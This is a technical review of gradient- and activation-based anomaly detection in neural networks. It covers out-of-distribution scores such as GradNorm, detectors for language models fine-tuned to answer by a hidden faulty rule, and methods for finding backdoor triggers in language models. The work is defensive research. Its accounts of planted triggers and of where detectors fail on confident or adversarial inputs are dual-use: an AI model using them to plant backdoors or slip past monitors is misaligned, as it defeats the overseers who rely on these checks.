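In every column, the first two rows add up to 1.8, so the two losses give the same information about confidence in this example, except that one has a large gradient where the other has a small one. Models are usually more confident on familiar inputs, so a small gradient is a sign of familiarity in a detector based on cross-entropy, while a large one is a sign of familiarity in GradNorm.

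If the model assigns the mushroom photograph to a vehicle class with a probability of 0.9999, the GradNorm gradient at the logits is nearly as large as possible and the cross-entropy gradient is nearly zero, so both detectors classify the photograph as familiar. The choice of loss determines which inputs produce small gradients, but both detectors can miss a confident mistake.

### Feature size times confidence

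GradNorm uses only the gradient with respect to the weights of the last layer, which turns a list of features h into logits. The weight from feature i to class j has the gradient h_i × (p_j − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives a product of two sums:

GradNorm score = (|h_1| + |h_2| + …) × (|p_1 − 1/C| + … + |p_C − 1/C|)

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second is the output factor from the table above, which rises with confidence. Both tend to be larger on familiar inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also finds that unfamiliar inputs tend to have features closer to zero.

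Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from four collections of organisms, scenes and textures that shared no classes with ImageNet. They compared GradNorm with several scores that need no gradient, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from a typical set, relative to the normal spread in each direction. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones pass, compared with the 95% that would pass by guessing.

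| Score | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 81.7% |
| Feature size alone | 0.747 | 71.0% |
| Top probability | 0.793 | 77.0% |
| Output factor alone | 0.817 | 73.2% |
| Energy | 0.827 | 71.0% |
| GradNorm | 0.863 | 54.7% |

On another network, a DenseNet, GradNorm's lead over energy was smaller, at 0.881 against 0.873.

The researchers also tried the cross-entropy of the model's own answer, treating a small gradient as a sign that an image was familiar. On SUN, one of the scene collections, GradNorm missed 46.5% of unfamiliar images. This version missed 48 percentage points more, or about 95%, which is no better than guessing.

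Huang and colleagues attribute GradNorm's advantage to its use of all the labels, but judging by their figures, this seems to be only part of the reason. With cross-entropy, the output factor is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the top probability, so by itself it ranks images exactly as p does. When images were scored by top probability, 80.0% of the SUN images passed, compared with 69.5% when they were scored by GradNorm's output factor alone. Using all the labels therefore accounts for about 10 points of that advantage.

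Most of the rest comes from the feature size, which helps GradNorm and harms the cross-entropy score. Suppose a familiar image has a feature size of 100 and a top probability of 0.7, and an unfamiliar one has 60 and 0.6. With ten classes, their GradNorm scores are 120 and 60, which correctly ranks the familiar image higher. Their cross-entropy gradients are 60 and 48, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar because its gradient is smaller. The familiar image's higher confidence shrinks its cross-entropy gradient, but its larger features more than offset this.

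### The same score without a gradient

GradNorm is exactly a product of feature size and an output factor, so a forward pass is enough to compute it. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) asked whether gradients contributed anything in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* They compared scores on six pairings of small image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10) and on the ImageNet test above.

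| Score | How it works | Small collections | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Feature size × output factor | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| GradNorm's output factor | No features | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | No features | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature size × energy | No gradient | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad | Average cross-entropy gradient size | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On the small collections, GradNorm's output factor did better alone than when multiplied by the feature size. On ImageNet, multiplying the feature size by energy beat GradNorm on all four collections. Energy has no upper limit, so it can still separate two images whose top probabilities are both close to one. Igoe and colleagues raised the average to 0.917 by changing how they measured feature size, but they chose that setting using the test images and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

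ExGrad averages the size of the cross-entropy gradient over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. This equals feature size multiplied by the sum of p_k × (1 − p_k), which shrinks as confidence rises. Its developers say the reason for its poor ImageNet result is unclear, but they suspect the large number of classes. Another possible explanation is that the two factors work against each other, since the sum alone scored 0.799. But that can't fully explain the result. When they reversed the sum so that it rose with confidence, multiplying by feature size still lowered the score, to 0.748.

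Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for why gradients should help detect anomalies. Lee and AlRegib proposed in 2020 that an unfamiliar input should produce a large gradient, because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. They used essentially the same loss as GradNorm but expected the opposite result. According to Huang and colleagues, Lee and AlRegib fed the gradient sizes into a second classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so that classifier could learn whether larger or smaller gradients indicated an unfamiliar input.

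In Huang and colleagues' tests, gradients from the early layers were the least informative. Gradients from the first block scored 0.764, those from all layers 0.811, and those from the last layer 0.863. If missing features caused the large gradients, the early layers should have been informative, because they extract features. Igoe and colleagues then added one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss, so that lowering it would require a classifier that also worked on real images. The last layer's gradients still did better than the whole network's, scoring 0.925 against 0.787.

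This is convincing evidence that GradNorm's success does not come from anything special about gradients. It applies less to methods that use the direction of gradients in earlier layers, because those methods don't reduce to two numbers from the forward pass.

### Where confidence misleads the score

Harder tests show GradNorm's weakness on confident mistakes. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that, for an ImageNet classifier, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.995 on handwritten digits and 0.939 on pictures of organisms. ImageNet-O contains images chosen because a standard classifier confidently assigns them to the wrong class. On that dataset, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

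Adversarial attacks deliberately produce confident mistakes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the top probability had an AUROC of 0.370 at separating attacked images from clean ones under a weak attack and 0.023 under a strong one. The attack made the model so confident in the wrong class that attacked images looked more familiar than clean ones. A score based on how far the internal features moved when the image was slightly altered reached 0.89 to 0.94. The experiment didn't include GradNorm, but its output factor would also rise with the model's confidence.

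Reversing the rule to treat high confidence as suspicious would catch these attacks, but it would also flag ordinary familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones on which the model has low confidence.

A ceiling on the output factor may cause a further problem. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard comparison of detectors, found GradNorm close to guessing on a CIFAR-10 classifier. GradNorm scored 0.549 on unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10 and 0.576 on those that don't, while the top probability scored 0.880 and 0.907. On an ImageNet classifier tested with very different images, GradNorm scored higher, 0.903 against 0.852.

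In *ADS-C* (2026), a CIFAR-10 classifier had a median top probability above 0.99999, so GradNorm's output factor would lie between 1.79998 and 1.8 for half the images. The top probability can still rank these images, because even a tiny difference affects a ranking. But GradNorm multiplies the output factor by feature size, so a 1% difference in feature size outweighs the difference in confidence. If feature size is a poor guide to anomalies for a particular network, the GradNorm score will be too.

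This explanation fits the numbers, but no one has tested it on the OpenOOD network. On a different CIFAR-10 classifier, Igoe and colleagues found that GradNorm scored 0.995 on house numbers, while its output factor alone scored 0.948, so feature size can also be very informative.

Results on network size weakly support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that making a ResNet three times as wide lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789, which they attribute to excess capacity. Igoe and colleagues note that larger networks tend to be overconfident, which makes scores based only on the output less reliable. But neither group measured how confidence changed GradNorm's score.

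### Using the gradient's direction

Newer detectors rely more on a gradient's direction than on its length, and they differentiate quantities whose gradients don't vanish with confidence. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the energy. Up to sign, the energy's gradient with respect to the logits is p, the vector of the model's probabilities, whose entries always sum to one. Its gradient with respect to the weights is therefore an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by those probabilities. For a confident model, this is approximately the gradient of the top logit.

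A full gradient has millions of entries, so one method projects it onto a much smaller set of directions, such as the average gradient of each class. Existing detectors then take the projected gradient as input in place of the usual features. One of these detectors, ReAct, caps unusually large values before computing an energy score. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, switching to gradients raised ReAct's average AUROC from 0.933 to 0.955.

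That gain comes almost entirely from Places, one of the four image collections. Gradients separated ImageNet from Places perfectly on the ResNet-50, while the best result on Places for any of the other three networks was 0.941. Without Places, the ResNet-50 averages are 0.938 for features and 0.939 for gradients. The evidence of a benefit is better on the other networks, where ReAct's average rose from 0.888 to 0.902 on a MobileNet, from 0.903 to 0.912 on a DenseNet and from 0.920 to 0.957 on a vision transformer.

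*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the top logit instead. In a well-trained network, inputs from the same class tend to have similar gradients, so the class-average gradients span a small space that contains most of a familiar input's gradient. The method subtracts the overall average gradient from a new input's gradient, then scores the input by the fraction of the remaining length that lies in this space. Because the score is a ratio, it depends much less on the gradient's size than on its direction. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six benchmarks, although it was not the best on every one.

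They also compared networks pretrained on large general datasets with networks of similar accuracy trained only on the task. Detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, including energy, often did worse on the pretrained networks, while detectors that look for inputs outside the usual region of features or gradients did better. If this pattern holds more widely, then as features improve, confidence becomes a less useful warning sign and the geometry of the network's internal representations becomes a more useful one.

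Another approach changes the network's features before computing the score. Gu, Qiao and Li (*Gradient Short-Circuit*, 2025) found that the gradients of the predicted class's logit point in consistent directions around a familiar image but conflict around an unfamiliar one. Their method sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero and computes the energy of the resulting logits. This should lower the score more for an unfamiliar image whose high score depends on a few accidental features than for a familiar image. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the method's AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.972 for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.936, compared with 0.925. To avoid rerunning the last part of the network, the method uses the gradient to estimate the new logits, so it could underestimate the change in the logits if their gradient with respect to the features is close to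 zero.

### Language models that answer by two rules

An overseer may face a subtler anomaly, in which a language model reaches a plausible answer to an ordinary-looking question by an unreliable route. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built models with this fault and compared activations and gradients as inputs to a detector.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects. Each prompt named a character. The training answers were correct for one set of names, which included Alice, but for the other set, which included Bob, they followed a faulty rule that was only sometimes right. The detector had to tell from the model's internal processing which way the model was answering.

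In Keenan and colleagues' test with two characters, the names in the prompts could have revealed the answer. To make that harder, EleutherAI used 16 truthful names and 16 faulty ones. The trusted examples contained only easy questions with four of the truthful names. The test contained hard questions with the 12 other truthful names and 12 faulty ones. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names or hard questions would therefore also flag many normal answers.

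They compared these kinds of information, among others:

- Activations are the values the model computes in its internal layers.
- Attribution features estimate, by attribution patching, how the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's output moved towards its average.
- Gradient norms record only the length of that gap's gradient at each attention head.

In one version of the test, the detector had only the trusted examples. In the other, it also had the unlabelled test examples, so it could look for a direction in which they varied unusually widely. The table gives AUROCs for the second version, with attribution features measured along each head's main directions of variation. The average covers ten datasets, five of which are shown.

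| Questions | Activations | Attribution features | Gradient norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.688 |
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.874 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.798 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.639 | 0.501 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.645 | 0.486 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.960 | 0.889 |

Activations performed clearly best on average. A more elaborate attribution feature, which also estimated effects on a small classifier applied to an inner layer, narrowed the gap by reaching 0.864. On the last dataset, both attribution features and gradient norms beat activations. The difference was larger when the detector had only trusted examples, with activations scoring at most 0.673 while attribution features reached 0.939.

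The average gap also depended heavily on the type of test. With only trusted examples, the best activation detector averaged 0.871 and the best attribution detector 0.852. Combining the two kinds of information did not significantly improve detection.

### Why the gradients did worse

The output softmax cannot have shrunk these gradients, because the researchers differentiated the margin between "Yes" and "No" instead of a probability. Saturated attention heads in later layers could still have hidden some effects, but EleutherAI did not measure them.

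At least part of the result has simpler explanations. The gradient norm, which did worst, discards the gradient's direction and the activation itself. Attribution features keep some of both and did better, but they covered only attention heads. EleutherAI separately found that, on several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of two late layers was important when the model switched between the two ways of answering. Features restricted to attention heads would miss it.

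Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report a fuller comparison, which includes Llama 3.1 8B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Detectors generally did worse on Llama, whichever kind of information they used. The averages below differ slightly from those in the first report. Two of the rows use the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are.

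| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with unlabelled test examples | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution features, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

Detection remained easy for arithmetic on Llama, but it was close to guessing for most other subjects. On three of them, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two sets of names on the hard questions, so there was little to detect. Llama did learn the faulty rule for city populations, yet the best detector scored only 0.581 there, compared with 0.987 on Mistral.

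Johnston and colleagues also found that attribution detectors sometimes did modestly better than guessing where activation detectors failed, and that the reverse was much less common. Attribution may therefore be worth running as a second check, even though it is weaker on average and simply merging it with activations did not help.

In a follow-up report, EleutherAI plotted both models' confidence, and Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions, where detection failed. If saturation had been the main obstacle for gradients, attribution features should have fallen less far behind activations on Llama than on Mistral. Instead, they matched activations on Mistral and fell behind on Llama under both scoring rules in the table.

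This is weak evidence against saturation, because the models differed in other ways. Llama also learned the faulty rules less strongly, and its internal states for the two sets of names were closer together, which explained the activation detectors' results well. Neither publication compares gradient size with confidence on individual questions, or checks whether attribution detectors do worse on the answers the model is most confident in. The experiments therefore show that gradients did worse than activations on average, but not that saturation was the reason.

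## Searching for backdoor triggers by gradient descent

A detector that flags unusual inputs can't reveal a backdoor until someone sends the trigger. Trigger inversion looks for the trigger beforehand. It needs only the model and a small set of normal inputs, not the training data required to search for poisoned examples.

For each answer an attacker might have chosen, the overseer uses gradient descent to design a pattern that makes the model give that answer to many normal inputs. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

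### Neural Cleanse

The approach goes back to 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, applied it to image classifiers. Their pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the pattern to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label t, gradient descent then adjusts m and Δ to minimize

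average cross-entropy of t on the altered images + λ × (sum of the mask)

The first term rewards patterns that make the model classify clean images as t, and the second rewards small patterns. The researchers adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images.

Once every label has a pattern, they find the median pattern size and the median distance from it. They multiply that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flag any label whose pattern is more than two of these units below the median size.

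This flagged all six backdoored models tested, which recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, and none of the clean ones. In two of the face models, it also flagged harmless labels, 23 in one and 1 in the other.

The gradients gave the search plenty of signal here. In a model that recognizes 1,283 people, the backdoored label's position in the size ranking settled after about 12 iterations. The search doesn't always find the attacker's pattern, though. In four models it found roughly the right shape in the right place, but in the other two it found a pattern elsewhere in the image, a sixth to an eleventh of the original's size, that set off the same backdoor.

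### Confidence makes the output gradient longer

A backdoored model is often very confident on normal inputs, but this doesn't shrink the search's gradient at the logits, because the search differentiates the cross-entropy of an answer t that the model currently rejects. That gradient is p − e_t, where p is the vector of the model's output probabilities and e_t is the one-hot vector for t. If the model gives its own answer s a probability of 0.9999 and t the remaining 0.0001, the gradient is 0.9999 along s and −0.9999 along t. Its length is 1.414, close to the maximum of √2. The length falls to 0.71 when the two answers are equally likely and approaches zero only when the model confidently answers t, which means the search has succeeded.

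If the gradient fades between the logits and the input, the cause must be the Jacobian, which describes how the logits respond to changes in the input. Suppose a network detects a trigger of four white corner pixels with the unit ReLU(a + b + c + d − 3), where each letter is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. In a photograph with a black corner, the unit is off, and its gradient stays at exactly zero until the average brightness of the four pixels passes 0.75. A search that starts from this photograph therefore gets no gradient from the unit, however large the gradient is at the logits.

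Changing the loss doesn't help with flatness inside the network, so the search has to try inputs farther away, by taking larger steps or starting from different points.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detection success depended on how much the backdoored model had been trained, but more training did not always lower it.

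### No tokens in between

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because tokens are discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move a token slightly from "cat" toward "dog". A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, and a gradient can't pass back through that lookup, so the search can't use it directly to choose which token to try next.

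In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) replace each trigger token with a weighted average of every embedding in the vocabulary (30,522 for the language model BERT). The weights are the softmax of a list of numbers w, each divided by a temperature, and gradient descent adjusts w. Because models are trained only on real tokens, their behaviour on mixtures is largely arbitrary. A mixture can therefore reach a very low loss even in a model with no backdoor, which produces a false alarm.

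Lowering the temperature pushes the weights towards a single token, but then the search tends to get stuck on a wrong one. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a rugged loss surface. The softmax formula suggests that saturation is another cause. With two tokens whose values of w differ by 1, the slope of the weights is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.00045 at a temperature of 0.1. So saturation can stall a trigger search, but it happens in the softmax that the researcher added to choose tokens and doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

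They address this by changing the temperature during the search. Whenever the loss is below a set bound, they halve the temperature. Otherwise they raise it fivefold, up to a limit of 2, and add random noise to w. This works because the true trigger should have a low loss at every temperature. If the loss stays high after the temperature drops, the search has probably settled on the wrong token and should back up.

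They tested the method on 1,584 language models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The table shows the share of test models each method correctly classified as backdoored or clean.

| Method | Sentiment | Named entities | Question answering | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 0.954 | 0.916 | 0.905 | 202–599 |
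| UAT (uses the gradient to pick real tokens) | 0.854 | 0.897 | 0.783 | 251–718 |
| ASCC (mixtures, no temperature changes) | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.695 | 209–640 |
| Genetic algorithm (no gradients) | 0.798 | 0.638 | 0.667 | 1,736–4,310 |

The genetic algorithm took six to nine times as long as dynamic bound-scaling and was less accurate on every task. So gradients were well worth using on these classifiers, provided the search could escape from wrong tokens.

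### A surface that is flat in most cases

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) encountered flatness directly in *LMSanitator*, which studies backdoors that an attacker plants in a general-purpose language model before anyone adapts it to a task. At that stage there is no target answer to guess. The trigger instead forces the model's output vector, its numerical summary of the text, to a value fixed by the attacker.

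Wei and colleagues therefore search for the vector rather than the trigger's words. They insert adjustable embeddings into normal sentences and optimize them to reproduce two effects of a trigger, moving the output vector far from its usual value and making the vectors of different sentences nearly identical.

They describe the loss surface of this search as "flat in most cases". On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, the search succeeded in only one of 20 runs on average.

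The loss's distance term compares output vectors directly and contains no answer probabilities, so confidence in an answer can't flatten it. The choice of loss may still cause some of the flatness. The slope of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so if the inserted embeddings barely change the output, the gradient is tiny. Attribution patching has the same problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wei and colleagues don't separate this effect from flatness inside the network.

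They cope in two main ways:

- They run the search 30 times per model, each time from different token embeddings, and penalize vectors they have already found.
- They start with a large learning rate, so that tiny gradients still move the embeddings, and cut it to a hundredth once any gradient exceeds 0.005.

On 960 models, half of them backdoored, this gave an average accuracy of 92.8%. Accuracy was 98.0% on the smaller BERT model and 85.4% on RoBERTa-large, from which the researchers infer that the search converges less easily on larger models. Without the learning-rate rule, the search hardly ever converged on the smaller RoBERTa, but the rule made no clear difference on the smaller BERT. Wei and colleagues also tried two publicly available backdoored models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With up to 1,000 runs on each, they found 11 of the 12 planted vectors.

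### Searching over tokens or over embeddings

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared searches for backdoor triggers with and without gradients. They fine-tuned language models of up to 4 billion parameters to classify reviews or questions, and planted triggers such as the phrase "Tell me seriously".

The token search scores every token in the allowed vocabulary, keeps the best 20, tries adding each possible token to those, and continues until the score stops improving. It uses no gradients. The embedding search uses gradient descent to build a sequence of embeddings one at a time, and these don't have to match real tokens.

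Both searches minimize the same objective, which is mainly the probability of the correct answer minus that of the suspected target, averaged over clean inputs. This difference alone doesn't reliably identify a trigger, because many ordinary words push a review towards "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives "magnificent" as an example and argues that a search should exclude such words. In one poisoned review classifier, "Effective" ranked first by this measure and "seriously" 830th.

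Li and colleagues penalize candidates that shift the model's internal features from those of the original class towards those of the target class. Words like "Effective" cause this shift, but the trigger changes the answer without making the model's internal features resemble those of a positive review. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

The table adds up the results over 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, with ten poisoned models for each. A method gets credit only if it also identifies the target answer. PICCOLO is an earlier gradient search over mixtures of words.

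| Method | Backdoors found (of 480) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Token search with penalty | 448 | 5 |
| Embedding search with penalty | 412 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 239 | 8 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 164 | 54 |
| Token search without penalty | 14 | 76 |

Replacing the token search with gradient descent lowered detection from 93% to 86%. Dropping the penalty, in a search that used no gradients, lowered it to under 3% and caused nearly every clean model to be flagged. False solutions were therefore a much bigger problem than weak gradients. Dynamic bound-scaling did far worse than in its developers' tests, but Li and colleagues had adapted it to newer models, and the developers had been able to set its threshold using models they knew to be clean or backdoored.

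The embedding search is also much faster. On a model with 600 million parameters, it took 20 minutes, while the token search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. But only the token search returns actual words. On the question-sorting task with the largest model, it recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted phrases, while dynamic bound-scaling recovered one and UAT recovered eight.

Confidence could have contributed to the embedding search's small disadvantage, because the search optimizes a difference in probability, whereas most trigger searches use cross-entropy. With two possible answers, the gradient of that difference with respect to the logits has length 2√2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of either answer. At a probability of 0.9999, the length is about 0.0003, compared with 1.414 for cross-entropy towards the target. Li and colleagues use Adam, which largely compensates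 for a gradient that is small overall, but an input at 0.9999 still contributes about 900 times less than one at 0.9. They instead suggest that the search did worse because the optimized embeddings need not resemble real tokens. Rerunning it with cross-entropy would help to show which explanation is right.

### Scanners that don't follow gradients

A chatbot can produce any text, so there is no short list of target answers to try. Gradient search has done badly in this setting. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models, roughly as many as random sampling of sentences. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points to a cause other than flatness, severe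 oscillation of the objective, which prevents the search from settling.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids the problem by looking for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A backdoored model that sees a normal prompt followed by the first token of the target text tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary after a range of harmless prompts. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt, so BAIT flags the model if a token leads to the same high-probability continuation every time. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives BAIT's average AUROC as 0.98 on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

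A scanner from Microsoft does recover triggers, by exploiting the model's memory of its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it write the rest, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects the fragments that recur most often and tests them as triggers on ordinary prompts, looking for these signs:

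- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate.
- The model's output becomes much more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

The second sign is based on confidence. When the planted behaviour is a fixed sentence, the trigger makes the output almost deterministic. This would shrink the gradient of the model's own answer, but it makes the trigger easier for this scanner to spot.

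The scanner doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single trigger token chosen at random activated the backdoor about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive to fragments. When fragments can activate the backdoor, a search over real tokens can make progress one token at a time, even if the gradient at a normal prompt is uninformative.

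Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It was tested on only 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, which adds that the method is designed for fixed triggers. The method relies on memorized text, so it may fail when the trigger is a theme or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with it.

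Other methods use a language model to search for triggers. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), one model proposes triggers and improves them using the suspect model's loss as a reward. Training the suspect model to resist these triggers cut the attack's average success rate by 76.2%. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how far each token's score lies above its average in a few clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top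 token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

Those models had well under a billion parameters, the task was synthetic, and the method needs both the original model and several clean fine-tunes of it. Methods that work on simple backdoors don't always work on harder ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activations to work backwards from a known harmful action to the kind of situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
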